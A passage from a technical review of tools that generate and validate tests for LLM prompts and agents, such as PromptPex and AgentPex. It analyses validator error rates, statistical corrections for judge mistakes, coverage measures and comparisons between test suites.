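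AgentPex uses separate model calls to extract different kinds of rules. Output rules cover what the agent tells the customer, such as a ban on subjective comments. Transition rules cover the order or combination of actions, such as a ban on calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same message. AgentPex extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules from the instructions for one airline agent.

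PromptPex asked its model to describe the input even where the prompt gave little detail. AgentPex tells its model to extract only rules the text explicitly states, and to return an empty list if there are none. Its instructions for extracting output rules forbid adding "general best practices", and those for transition rules require the exact sentence from the text. For example, the model must not add a rule about checking a customer's identity before changing an airline booking unless the agent's instructions contain it, even if it knows that a careful airline would do this.

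AgentPex doesn't apply this policy everywhere. For each customer request, a model also predicts a plan, the list of tool calls the agent should make. In the paper's main example, a customer has booked some flights by mistake and the agent correctly cancels two of them. AgentPex deducts points partly because the agent didn't look up the reservations again afterwards, a step that comes from the predicted plan. The explicit rules can also look doubtful. One printed example forbids cancelling a reservation straight after sending a certificate because a "refund must follow verification", but that reason doesn't obviously rule out the sequence.

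Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that one instruction can also appear on two lists. A model might list the ban on writing to the customer during a tool call under both the output rules and the transition rules. AgentPex would then deduct points from the overall score twice for the same mistake, making the failure look worse than it was.

Sharma and colleagues evaluated AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are older models. An agent earns a full score when it leaves the database in the right state and gives the customer the right information. Claude earned a full score on 58 traces, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them.

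Those violations vary in importance. Of the 723 recorded for Claude, 449 involved writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which often makes no difference to the customer. The seven cases in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check are far more serious. AgentPex's output-rule score was only moderately good at separating failed traces from successful ones, reaching 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model, gpt-5-mini, both extracted the rules and judged the traces, so a badly extracted rule can lead it to record correct behaviour as a violation.

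The paper evaluates existing traces and leaves generating test inputs to future work. Microsoft's project page, however, describes a tool that extracts "explicit and implicit" rules and inverts them to generate tests. Microsoft also reports that tests from Agent-Pex and PromptPex expose non-compliance better than baseline tests do, but the page gives no figures and the paper contains no such experiment.

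### What each source of constraints costs

PromptPex's inferred specification excluded "ice cream". With declared features, somebody would have to list the kinds of word to test, and would include compounds only if they thought of them. A model that may only quote the prompt would return "a word", which leaves open whether compounds count.

Inference takes the least effort, since it needs only the prompt, but its errors are easy to miss because an invented restriction looks just like a real one. Declaring features takes time and knowledge of the domain. BMW's experts had to help choose features and constraint rules for navigation, and then again for car control. But the tests can reflect what the developers know about real users, even if it isn't in the prompt, and they come with an answer key.

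Quoted rules are the easiest to verify, because a developer can compare each one with the prompt. But quotations can't fill gaps in the prompt, and prompts usually describe outputs in more detail than inputs. All the airline rules printed in the paper concern the agent's conduct, not what a customer may ask. A generator built on such rules would still need an input specification from another source.

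Quoting the prompt can also miss rules that exist elsewhere. *AdaT²* (2026) points out that an agent's policy may be partly in the documents it consults or in the code of its tools. AgentPex reads the instructions and the tool descriptions but not that code. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) generates tests from recorded conversations instead of the prompt. In one test, a customer asks for reservation details before the reservation has been identified, and the agent passes only if it asks which one the customer means. Recorded conversations show only what an agent did, so the generator has to supply the expected behaviour itself, as *AdaT²* notes.

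Developers can also declare constraints by correcting a list that a model has inferred. In ASSERT, an open-source tool that Microsoft (2026) announced in June, a model drafts a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours from a written description, and people can correct it before the tool generates any tests. PromptPex similarly lets people edit its specifications. With both tools, the benefit depends on how carefully somebody reads the draft.

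### Measuring how much of a prompt the tests exercise

A correct list of constraints still doesn't show whether a set of tests exercises all of them. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, published in July, propose a measure for prompts that ask a model to write a program. They divide the prompt into requirements and give a language model the prompt together with one test. They then artificially increase the model's attention to one requirement at a time. If the test now seems less surprising to the model, they count that requirement as covered:

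H(T | R, with emphasis on Rᵢ) − H(T | R) < τ

Here T is the test, R is the full set of requirements, Rᵢ is the emphasised requirement, and τ is a threshold at or below zero. H measures surprise, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the test following from the requirements. The coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program leaves out the −1 case. Tests with the inputs (1, 5) and (7, 13) run every line of this program and pass, so ordinary code coverage is 100%. Prompt coverage shows that no test checks the −1 requirement, and adding a test with (7, 5) exposes the fault.

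Tambon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano write additional tests for faulty programs from two coding benchmarks. When they marked the uncovered requirements in the prompt, the new tests detected 48.9% of the faults on one benchmark and 57.4% on the other. When they instead marked the uncovered lines of the faulty program, the tests detected 18.2% and 23.5%. Part of this gap may come from what the model read, since a model that reads a faulty program can easily copy the mistake into a test's expected answer. On the first benchmark, the code-guided tests triggered 61.4% of the faults but detected only 18.2%. The experiment had no condition in which the model received the prompt without coverage marks, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of reading the prompt.

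The method also needs access to a model's internal attention, so closed models can't be used to compute coverage. Tambon and colleagues tested it only on prompts that ask for Python programs, where the tests run on the finished code. They did not try it on prompts like the part-of-speech prompt, where every test sends a new input to the model.

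## How validators decide, and how their errors change the results

A validator has to apply the constraints to each test input, whether the tool infers them, takes them from a declared list or quotes them from the prompt. It can judge only from the material it receives, so different validator designs tend to make different mistakes.

### Models that read a specification or a whole prompt

PromptPex's validator judges inputs only by the extracted input specification, so it repeats any mistake in that specification. One of the prompts that Sharma and colleagues tested sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and the extracted specification made these categories part of the definition of a news article. A validator that applies this definition strictly will reject a restaurant review, although the developer may well want to know what the prompt does with one. Similarly,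 the model wrongly put the rule about English in the image prompt's input specification, so the validator will reject a picture description in French.

A specification can also be too permissive. Another prompt extracts companies, people and themes from a text. The prompt doesn't state the text's length or language, and its specification allowed any length and any language. If the surrounding software sends only short English press releases, the validator will accept many inputs that never occur.

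A model that reads the whole prompt with the input isn't affected by such mistakes. The part-of-speech prompt's "Unknown" answer, for example, gives it a reason to accept "shenative". But it has to separate input conditions from output instructions on every test, and may do so inconsistently. It might reject a 100-word description on one test because it applies the image prompt's ambiguous 80-word limit to the user's description, then accept one just as long on the next because it applies the limit to the finished prompt. An extracted specification fixes one interpretation for every test, and the developer can read it.

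Some systems repair a faulty test instead of rejecting it. Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, tested a simulated oil cooler for a ship's engine. One model proposed relations that should hold, for example that a higher engine load eventually raises the oil temperature. A stronger model then checked these relations against the cooler's specification, corrected any errors and recorded its changes. Repair saves tests, but it can hide a validator's mistakes. A validator that wrongly accepts only single words might change "ice cream" to "cream". If it did not record the change, the developer would have no original input to inspect.

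### Programs, votes and human reviewers

A program gives the same verdict on the same input every time, and it can check exact limits. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used programs to screen inputs for competitive programming problems. In one problem, a and b must be between 1 and 100, and c between 1 and 10,000. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a Python validator from each problem statement, then ran it on official test inputs they knew to be valid. If the validator rejected any of them, GPT-4o received the error message and tried again. This produced 289 validators that accepted all the official inputs, 280 of them on the first attempt.

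The procedure detects only false rejections. If a program wrongly requires c to be below 10,000, a valid example in which c is exactly 10,000 will expose the mistake. But if the program has no upper limit, no valid example can reveal the missing limit. A program that accepts everything would also pass. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee correct validators.

Programs have more trouble checking whether a test makes sense. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, which generates test cases for agents and regenerates any that don't follow the required data format. This check catches broken files like PromptPex's scrambled refund test, but not a correctly formatted case that makes no sense.

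Yang and colleagues added a second filter based on agreement. They ran each input through many programs that a contest site had marked as correct solutions, and discarded the input if more than 5% of the programs gave inconsistent results. Correct programs should agree on a valid input, but they may do anything on an invalid one.

A vote among several models is the nearest equivalent to a collection of correct solutions, which prompts don't come with. Suppose each of three models wrongly rejects 10% of valid inputs and wrongly accepts 25% of invalid ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers these rates to 2.8% and 15.6%. Accepting only what all three accept lowers false acceptances to 1.6% but raises false rejections to 27.1%. But independence is a strong assumption. If the specification says "a single word", all three models will reject "ice cream", and voting won't correct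 the error.

A human reviewer who knows the software can judge whether an input belongs to the intended set, even where the prompt doesn't describe that set. Kulshreshtha and colleagues note that earlier studies of model-written test relations still called for a domain expert to validate them. But reviewers are slow, and a badly designed process can bias them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. A judge model checked whether each recommended item was in the catalogue, and people labelled a sample to check the judge, but the labelling form showed them the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this biases the labels towards the verdict, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

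### What a filter does to a set of tests

Let p be the share of generated inputs that are valid, r the share of valid inputs that the validator wrongly rejects, and a the share of invalid inputs that it wrongly accepts. After filtering, the share of valid inputs among the tests that remain is:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

The numerator counts the valid inputs that the validator keeps, and the denominator counts everything it keeps. Suppose a generator writes 100 tests, 80 of them valid, and the validator has r = 10% and a = 25%:

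| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Invalid | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The filter raises the share of valid tests from 80% to 93.5% (72 of 77). It also discards eight tests the developer would have wanted, more than a third of everything it discards.

Medical researchers use the same formula to calculate the probability that someone who tests positive has a disease. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula and calls the result the positive predictive value. It depends on how common the disease is as well as how good the test is. Similarly, the same validator gives different results with different generators. If only 50 of the 100 inputs were valid, the filter would keep 45 valid inputs and about 12 invalid ones, so only 78% of the remaining tests would be valid.

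Filtering raises the share of valid inputs only if the validator accepts valid inputs more often than invalid ones, that is, if r + a is less than 1.

### Recovering the true share

Without labels, the developer sees only that the validator kept 77 of the 100 tests. This is lower than the 80 that are valid because the eight false rejections outnumber the five false acceptances. The share of tests that the validator keeps, q, is:

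q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If the developer knows both error rates, solving for p gives the true share:

p = (q − a) / (1 − r − a)

In the example, this is (0.77 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.25) = 0.52 / 0.65 = 0.80.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents the same estimator. Both papers express it in terms of sensitivity (1 − r) and specificity (1 − a).

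Lee and colleagues also show that the raw figure is too high when the true share of valid inputs is below a / (a + r) and too low when it is above. With the example's error rates, this threshold is 71%. A generator with 95% valid inputs would appear to have 87%, and one with 50% would appear to have 57.5%. The raw figures therefore make generators look more alike than they are.

Estimating r and a requires inputs that people have labelled, and a small sample can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labels for a film catalogue included only three items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Small errors in the estimates also have larger effects on the corrected rate as 1 − r − a approaches zero. At zero, the validator accepts valid and invalid inputs equally often, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator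 for outcome misclassification* explains that the measurement then contains no information about the true share.

The correction may not be justified even with a fair-sized sample. Suppose the generator has written 10,000 tests, and the developer labels a random 100 and finds the proportions in the table. The corrected estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points by the variance formula of Lee and colleagues. The labelled sample alone gives the same estimate, because 80 of the 100 tests were valid, and its margin is smaller, at about 8 points.

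A method called PPI++ uses both sources of information. It starts from the labelled share and adjusts it based on the difference between the validator's acceptance rate on all the tests and its rate on the labelled ones. In the example, this would reduce the margin to about 6 points. In simulations, Fiedler (2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*) found PPI++ more dependable than the older correction, especially with weak judges.

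One advantage of the older correction, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it remains valid when the share of valid inputs changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. A developer who changes the generator could then reuse the old error rates without labelling new tests. But *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that the method needs unbiased accuracy estimates for the specific application, and a new generator may change the error rates too.

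Fiedler reports a case in which judge models graded biology answers from two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, 1 − r − a was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In biology, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher.

The same reversal could occur when a developer compares generators. Suppose 90% of a more inventive generator's inputs are valid, but the validator wrongly rejects 30% of those valid inputs because they look unusual. The validator then keeps 65.5% of all the tests. Correcting this figure with the old r of 10% gives an estimate of 62% valid, so the new generator appears much worse than the old one at 80%.

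### Rejections that depend on the result

The measured failure rate also depends on which valid tests the validator discards, and r and a don't tell us that. Suppose the model under test fails 16 of the 80 valid tests (20%). If the eight false rejections are a random selection, they will usually include one or two of the failures, and the rate will stay at about 20%. If all eight are failing tests, eight failures remain among the 72 valid tests, and the measured rate falls to 11%.

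If the model also fails all five of the invalid tests that the validator accepted, the developer sees 13 failures in 77 tests, or 17%. This is close to the true rate, but half of the real failures are missing and five of the reported ones come from invalid inputs. The correction can't detect this, because r and a are the same in every case.

Errors also offset each other in real data. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but together they changed the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

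False rejections are likely to fall on failing tests, because an unusual input, such as a sentence containing "shenative", can make the model under test fail and also look wrong to a validator. Inverse rules are designed to produce such inputs. In the March 2025 experiments with PromptPex, discarding the tests that the validator marked as invalid would have removed 27% of the failures. Many of those inputs may really have been invalid, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many.

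Agreement filters have a similar weakness. Suppose 6% of the supposedly correct programs contain a bug that only a rare valid input exposes. These programs will disagree with the rest on that input, so the 5% rule will discard the input. This matters less to Yang and colleagues, who were looking for inputs that make programs slow. A developer testing for wrong answers would lose some of the most useful tests.

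### When the generator and the validator share a mistake

PromptPex's generator and validator share a specification, so its high pass rate could hide a mistake in that specification. How the developer can discover such a mistake depends on its direction.

Suppose the specification is too broad because it allows text in any language, while the software handles only English. The generator writes 30 of its 100 tests in other languages, and the validator accepts 98 of the 100. Only about 70% of the tests are actually valid, and a person who knows the software will notice the problem after reading a few of them.

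Now suppose the specification is too narrow, as with "a single word". The generator writes only single words, and the validator again accepts 98 of 100. Nearly all of these tests are valid, so labelling them reveals no errors. The false rejection rate on them will be close to zero, even though the validator would reject every compound a real user sent.

Human labels don't help if the reviewers rely on the same specification as the validator. The reviewers will agree with the validator, so both error rates will appear near zero and the correction will barely change the raw figure.

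A generator and a validator built on similar models may share mistakes even when the specification is correct. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* addresses the broader objection that one language model shouldn't be trusted to judge another by checking its judge against human labels and reporting the remaining error. The judge came from the same company as one of the four recommender models, so the paper also tested whether the judge favoured that model. The judge's average error was almost the same for that model's items (−0.041) as for the others' (−0.039). This is good evidence against favouritism, but models from different companies can still misinterpret a task in the same way.

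### Checking the validator

Developers can check a validator in several ways, and each check has its own blind spot:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use a validator from a different model family | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes in a specification that both models read |
| Label a random sample by hand | Both kinds of error on the generated tests | Valid inputs that the generator never writes |
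| Run known-valid examples | False rejections, including those caused by a narrow specification | False acceptances |
| Read the rejected inputs | False rejections, and often their cause | False acceptances, and inputs that the generator never writes |

Changing the model takes the least work, but the results can be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues scored their agent tests with two different judge models. The judges assessed the agents' behaviour rather than the tests' validity, but the same difficulty applies to validators. With one judge, SafeAudit found unsafe behaviour that existing safety rules didn't prevent in 56% of its email tests, against 32% for a simpler generator. With the other, the figures were 46% and 34%. SafeAudit led with both judges, but its lead was 24 percentage points with the first and 12 with the second, and the comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

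A second model is more useful if it also extracts its own list of constraints from the prompt, so the developer can compare the two lists. If only one list forbids links in customer chats, for example, that constraint is worth rechecking against the prompt. Both models may still invent the same restriction, which this comparison would not catch.

A hand-labelled sample should include both accepted and rejected inputs, and reviewers should label them before they see the validator's verdicts. The sample also needs enough invalid inputs. Among 100 random tests from the example, only 20 are invalid. If the validator wrongly accepts 5 of those, its actual rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. When a generator writes almost no invalid inputs, the developer has to add some, such as "The dog barked; cat".

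Known-valid examples are most useful when they come from real use rather than the generator, because users will send compounds whether or not the specification allows them. If the validator accepts all 50 out of 50 such examples, its false rejection rate on similar inputs is probably below 6%.

Reading the rejected inputs is often the quickest way to find a serious mistake. The example has only 23 of them, and 8 are valid. PromptPex's validator cites the line of the specification behind each rejection, so the developer may find that one bad line caused several wrong rejections. The developer can also read the failing tests that the filter kept. In the case with 13 such failures, these include all five false acceptances, so the developer would find every error by reading 36 of the 100 tests. If the model had passed some of the wrongly accepted inputs, those errors would stay hidden, but they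 would lower the measured failure rate only slightly.

Developers can also run the rejected inputs through the prompt instead of deleting them. If the model fails on these much more often than on the accepted ones, the filter may be removing real failures. The failure rate may also be higher because the rejected inputs are invalid, so a person has to read the failing ones to find out which explanation is right.

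## What controlled comparisons of test suites show

A developer could ask a strong model to write tests for a prompt without first extracting specifications. PromptPex's extra steps are worthwhile only if its tests expose more real problems than tests written this way. Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches twice, for the March 2025 paper and, with more prompts and newer models, for the February 2026 revision.

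### The two evaluations

In the first evaluation, GPT-4o wrote the tests for eight prompts and also judged the outputs. In the second, gpt-5 wrote tests for 22 prompts and o4-mini judged the outputs. Each evaluation ran the tests on four models. The second used only models that the team hosted itself (gpt-oss, gemma2:9b, qwen2.5:3b and llama3.2:1b), so it included none of the large commercial models that many developers use.

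The competing tests came from a *baseline*, in which the same generator received the prompt and detailed instructions but no extracted rules. It was instructed to work out what the prompt does and what counts as valid input, then write realistic, varied tests that cover typical and borderline cases and probe for weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues revised these instructions several times and included every quality that PromptPex enforces. The baseline is therefore much harder to beat than a bare request for tests, although the same team tuned both it and PromptPex.

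Sharma and colleagues treat the suite with the higher non-compliance rate as the better one. These are the averages from the first evaluation, with the models ordered by how often they failed:

| Model under test | PromptPex tests | Baseline tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest failures | 8% | 1% | 7 points |
| Second | 13% | 11% | 2 points |
| Third | 28% | 16% | 12 points |
| Most failures | 51% | 50% | 1 point |

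PromptPex led on all four models, but two of the leads were only 1 and 2 points. If each suite held about 200 tests, chance could easily produce leads that small, but would be unlikely to produce the other two, of 7 and 12 points. Even the larger leads call for some caution because they are averages over only eight prompts. A 7-point average could come from a single prompt on which PromptPex led by 56 points. On some prompts, the baseline caused more failures.

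The second evaluation is better evidence because it covers nearly three times as many prompts. PromptPex again led on all four models. Its advantage was clearest on gpt-oss, the strongest of the four, which seldom failed the baseline's tests.

A near tie on the weakest model is unsurprising, because a model that adds "Output:" to every answer will fail almost any test of the part-of-speech prompt, and a carefully chosen sentence will reveal hardly any more failures than an ordinary one. Harder tests are more useful when the model usually obeys the prompt. The first evaluation fits this explanation only loosely, though, since the largest lead was on the second-weakest model.

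Sharma and colleagues also recommend using the tests to choose a model. In the second evaluation, the models' failure rates differed clearly, and gemma2:9b and qwen2.5:3b handled the part-of-speech prompt well despite their small size. A developer who can use a cheaper model for one prompt saves money on every call. But choosing a model this way doesn't require PromptPex to outperform the baseline. In the first evaluation, the baseline tests ranked the four models in the same order, with failure rates spread slightly further apart, from 1 to 50%.

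### How much the inverse rules contribute

In the first evaluation, tests from inverse rules averaged a non-compliance rate 8.5 percentage points higher than tests from ordinary rules. In the second, tests from inverse rules did better on every model, with the largest gain on gpt-oss. This comparison is better controlled than the one with the baseline, because both groups of tests share a specification, generator and judge.

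The inverse rules may account for most of PromptPex's advantage. Averaged over the four models in the first evaluation, 25% of PromptPex's tests failed, compared with 19.5% of the baseline's. PromptPex writes one inverse for each rule and the same number of tests for both, so the two groups of tests should be about equal in size. If they were, about 20.8% of the tests from ordinary rules failed, compared with about 29.3% of those from inverse rules. The failure rate for ordinary rules would then be little more than one percentage point above the baseline's.

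The baseline's instructions mention weaknesses only in general terms, whereas an inverse rule gives the generator one specific violation to target. A fairer comparison would tell the baseline to name a particular way the model might break the prompt before writing each test, but neither evaluation did this. If that baseline performed as well as the inverse rules, developers could get most of the benefit from a simpler tool that doesn't extract rules, though they would lose the link between each test and a rule.

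### What a higher failure rate measures

A test counts as a failure when the compliance judge reports a breach. A suite can therefore score higher because its inputs are harder or because the judge wrongly reports more breaches in the resulting outputs. The same doubt applies to STELLAR's searches, which also count failures identified by a model.

On the strongest model in the first evaluation, the judge flagged breaches in only 1% of outputs from baseline tests, so its rate of false alarms on those outputs was at most 1%. False alarms could explain PromptPex's 8% only if the judge were much less reliable on outputs from PromptPex's inputs than on outputs from ordinary ones.

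That could happen when a test covers a case the prompt doesn't address. The news-sorting prompt does not specify what to do with an article that fits two categories. PromptPex generated a test about Google announcing progress in quantum computing, which fits both Business and Sci/Tech, while the baseline generated no ambiguous articles. If a model answers with both categories, the judge has to decide whether the prompt forbids that answer, even though the prompt never mentions the case. Either way, the test is useful because it shows the developer what to add to the prompt. But if the judge decides the answer is forbidden, the non-compliance rate counts a gap in the prompt as a mistake by the model.

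Sharma and colleagues offer other examples as evidence that PromptPex's tests are more creative than the baseline's. For a prompt that extracts the names of AI models from text, PromptPex generated unfamiliar names such as ReinforceNet. For a prompt that writes in the style of Shakespeare, its test was a request for an excuse note about undone chores, while the baseline's tests kept to traditional themes. PromptPex's inputs look harder and are the kind a real user might send, but the team picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common such tests were. PromptPex's tests were also consistently shorter than the baseline's, which may suit a part-of-speech prompt better than one that summarises long reports.

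A compliance judge is most likely to be lenient towards a related model. In the second evaluation, the judge, o4-mini, and one of the models under test, gpt-oss, both come from OpenAI. Leniency towards gpt-oss would lower its failure rate on both suites, so it is unlikely to have created PromptPex's lead, but it could make gpt-oss look better than the other three models.

### Validity scored against the tool's own specification

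Inputs that the prompt was never meant to handle can also raise a suite's failure rate. Sharma and colleagues therefore used a model to check the tests against the input specification. It classified 73% of the failing tests as valid in the first evaluation, and almost every generated test as valid in the second.

The first figure weakens the first evaluation's result. If 27% of PromptPex's failures on each model came from invalid inputs, failures on valid inputs made up about 6, 9, 20 and 37% of its tests on the four models. The baseline's rates, without this deduction, were 1, 11, 16 and 50%, so PromptPex would lead on two models and trail on two. This calculation is deliberately unfavorable to PromptPex, because some of the baseline's failures were probably invalid too, and excluding invalid tests from the total would also raise PromptPex's rates. It still shows that the comparison needs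 validity figures for both suites.

The two validity figures do not measure an improvement, because the first covers only failing tests, where invalid inputs may well be more common, and the second covers all tests. The generator, the validator and most of the prompts also changed between the evaluations. gpt-5 may follow a specification more closely than GPT-4o did, but o4-mini may also be a more lenient validator, or the new specifications may exclude fewer inputs.

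A high score would not show that the specification is right, because the generator and the validator both work from it. The chat-rating prompt could score 100% both before and after a developer deleted the invented ban on links.

According to Microsoft's glossary, a single model extracts the specification, writes the tests and checks their validity. The second evaluation used a different model to check validity. This may catch tests that gpt-5 wrongly treated as following the specification, but not a mistake in the specification itself.

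The baseline's tests could have provided a better check of the input specification, because their generator never received it and had to work out from the prompt which inputs were valid. When the validator rejects one of these tests, either the baseline misread the prompt or the specification is too narrow, and a person can read the prompt to decide which. According to the glossary, PromptPex's evaluation can check the validity of baseline tests as well as its own. However, the revised paper gives validity counts only for PromptPex's tests and omits the baseline counts, which could have exposed a bad specification. Even those counts would miss any restriction that both generators invented.

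### Groundedness and agreement

Sharma and colleagues used two further measures to check the output rules. *Groundedness* is the share of extracted rules that a judge model finds in the prompt, so invented rules lower it. *Spec agreement* compares the original prompt with one rebuilt from the extracted rules and a short statement of the task, and is meant to fall when the extraction misses rules. The reported averages are 89% for groundedness and 96.8% for spec agreement.

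A groundedness of 89% means that about one rule in nine had no basis in the prompt. The news prompt was the main exception to the otherwise high scores. Its extracted rules required the category name alone, although the prompt doesn't specify whether an explanation may follow. Learning of that gap may help a developer, but the rule is hard to test because the compliance judge reads only the prompt. If a model adds an explanation, a judge that follows its instructions should pass the output, so the test won't catch the violation it was written to detect.

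Spec agreement has deeper problems. Its cosine similarity stays at 1 if every failure rate doubles, and the largest rates dominate the result. On the original prompts, the baseline's tests in the first evaluation had average failure rates of 1, 11, 16 and 50%. Suppose a rebuilt prompt had rates of 15, 11, 16 and 50%, so that the strongest model failed fifteen times as often:

(1·15 + 11·11 + 16·16 + 50·50) / (53.65 × 55.70) = 2,892 / 2,988 ≈ 0.968

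The paper reports 96.8% as an average agreement, so a rebuilt prompt could reach that score and still have lost something important for the model a developer is most likely to choose.

The choice of tests weakens the check further. Sharma and colleagues ran the baseline's tests on both prompts, reasoning that PromptPex's own tests would favour the rules they came from. This was sensible, but the baseline's tests expose fewer failures, and two prompts that both pass easy tests may still differ on hard ones. The task statement can also hide missing rules. For the part-of-speech prompt, a sentence such as "return the word's tag from this list" already conveys most of the requirements. The paper doesn't report a run with that statement alone, which would have shown how much the rules added.

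The two averages are also identical in both versions of the paper, although the models changed and the number of prompts rose from 8 to 22. An exact match on both measures would be a remarkable coincidence, and the figures fit an average over eight prompts much better than one over 22. The revised paper calls the Shakespeare prompt an exception and reports 99.9% agreement without it. If the overall average weights all prompts equally, the Shakespeare prompt must have scored about 75% in a set of eight, or about 32% in a set of 22. Failure rates cannot be negative, so a cosine similarity as low as 32% would require the rebuilt prompt to fail mostly on models that handled the original well.

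Sharma and colleagues probably carried both averages over from the first version. Another passage in the revision also looks like a leftover, since it names gpt-oss as the model that extracts the specifications, while the method description names gpt-5. If so, the paper contains no measurement of how faithfully gpt-5 extracts rules or how well extraction works on the 14 or more prompts added in the revision.

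### Tests from executable specifications

Both evaluations rely on models to judge outputs. Sharma and colleagues tried to avoid this in their experiment with the Hypothesis library by turning the output rules into an *executable oracle*, a program that either computes the expected output for an input or checks that the output has the required properties. A developer could rerun the tests after every change without paying for a judge or worrying about its mistakes.

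How well this works depends on the output. For the part-of-speech prompt, a few lines of code can check that an answer is a permitted tag and nothing else, more reliably than any language model can. Computing the correct tag is harder, because the oracle would need its own part-of-speech tagger.

For the prompt that rewrites a paragraph, one remaining superficial check forbids new numbers. That check would wrongly reject a rewrite that changed "a dozen" to "12" and wrongly accept one that reversed the meaning of a sentence without changing any numbers. A developer could not fix the oracle by adding a few more checks.

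Sharma and colleagues argue that inverse rules find harder inputs than random sampling does. This is plausible, but they report no failure rates for the Hypothesis tests, so the claim rests only on their description.

### What other researchers have run

No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison with the baseline. *Imprompt* (2026) comes closest, because it reuses some of PromptPex's tests. It introduces a language for writing prompts as small programs, and it evaluates the language partly on five PromptPex prompts with 67 tests. As a point of comparison, it also ran the original natural-language prompts on three small models, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The share of correct outputs varied widely:

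| Prompt | Tests | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi 3.5 Mini | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news articles | 6 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Extract companies, people and themes | 18 | 33.3% | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| Extract names | 12 | 0% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Tag parts of speech | 13 | 0% | 38.5% | 92.3% |
| Add formatting to paragraphs | 18 | 55.6% | 27.8% | 77.8% |

These results support the claim that the tests distinguish between models. They are also consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that Gemma 2 9B handles the part-of-speech prompt well. They are not directly comparable with PromptPex's failure rates, because GPT-5.4 received the test input and could mark a permitted but wrong tag as a failure.

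Llama's paragraph-test score in the table is doubtful. *Imprompt* gives Llama's overall accuracy as 14.9%, or 10 of the 67 tests, but the table's rows add up to 20 passes. The two totals agree only if Llama failed all 18 paragraph tests rather than the 8 the table implies. This correction would also remove the odd result that Llama, the smallest model, beat Phi at formatting paragraphs.

The most useful evidence for judging PromptPex's measure comes from another part of the experiment, in which the software let the models produce only text that fitted a formal description of the output. For the part-of-speech prompt, this limited them to the permitted tags and fallback answers, which ruled out stray explanations. Gemma got only 4 of the 13 tests right in this mode, compared with 12 when it ran the original prompt. PromptPex's compliance judge, which reads the output without the input, would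 presumably have passed all 13, so a developer who relied on the non-compliance rate would have concluded that the change had made the prompt safer.

*Imprompt* had the same limitation that Sharma and colleagues encountered with Hypothesis. Its formal descriptions can specify a list of tags or a pattern of formatting marks, but they can't express a requirement to write like Shakespeare. *Imprompt* chose five prompts with program-like features, so its results provide little evidence about open-ended prompts.

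Anyone who reuses PromptPex's tests should also check where the expected outputs came from. If a model wrote them, the tool stores a score beside each one. According to Microsoft's documentation, a score of −1 means that the output stayed below the quality threshold after several attempts and should not be trusted. The rejected output evidently stays in the file, so someone who ignores the scores could test against wrong answers.

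Research on tests for ordinary code gives a reason to repeat such comparisons as models improve. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) reran four specialised test generators, originally evaluated mostly with GPT-3.5, using newer models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3). They also added a plain approach, which asks the model for tests and returns any errors to it for up to five rounds of repair. On six Java projects with 393 classes, the plain approach's tests executed 49.95% of the lines of code, compared with 42.43% for the best specialised tool, HITS. The plain approach also needed fewer requests to the model than HITS, although SymPrompt, another specialised tool, needed fewer than half as many as the plain approach.

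PromptPex has already passed one such test. In its second evaluation, the baseline also used gpt-5, and PromptPex's tests still caused more failures. However, the comparison by Konstantinou and colleagues used a better measure. Besides counting executed lines, they calculated a *mutation score*, the share of small faults deliberately planted in the program that the tests detect. The plain approach detected 33.82%, while the best specialised tool on this measure detected 28.40%.

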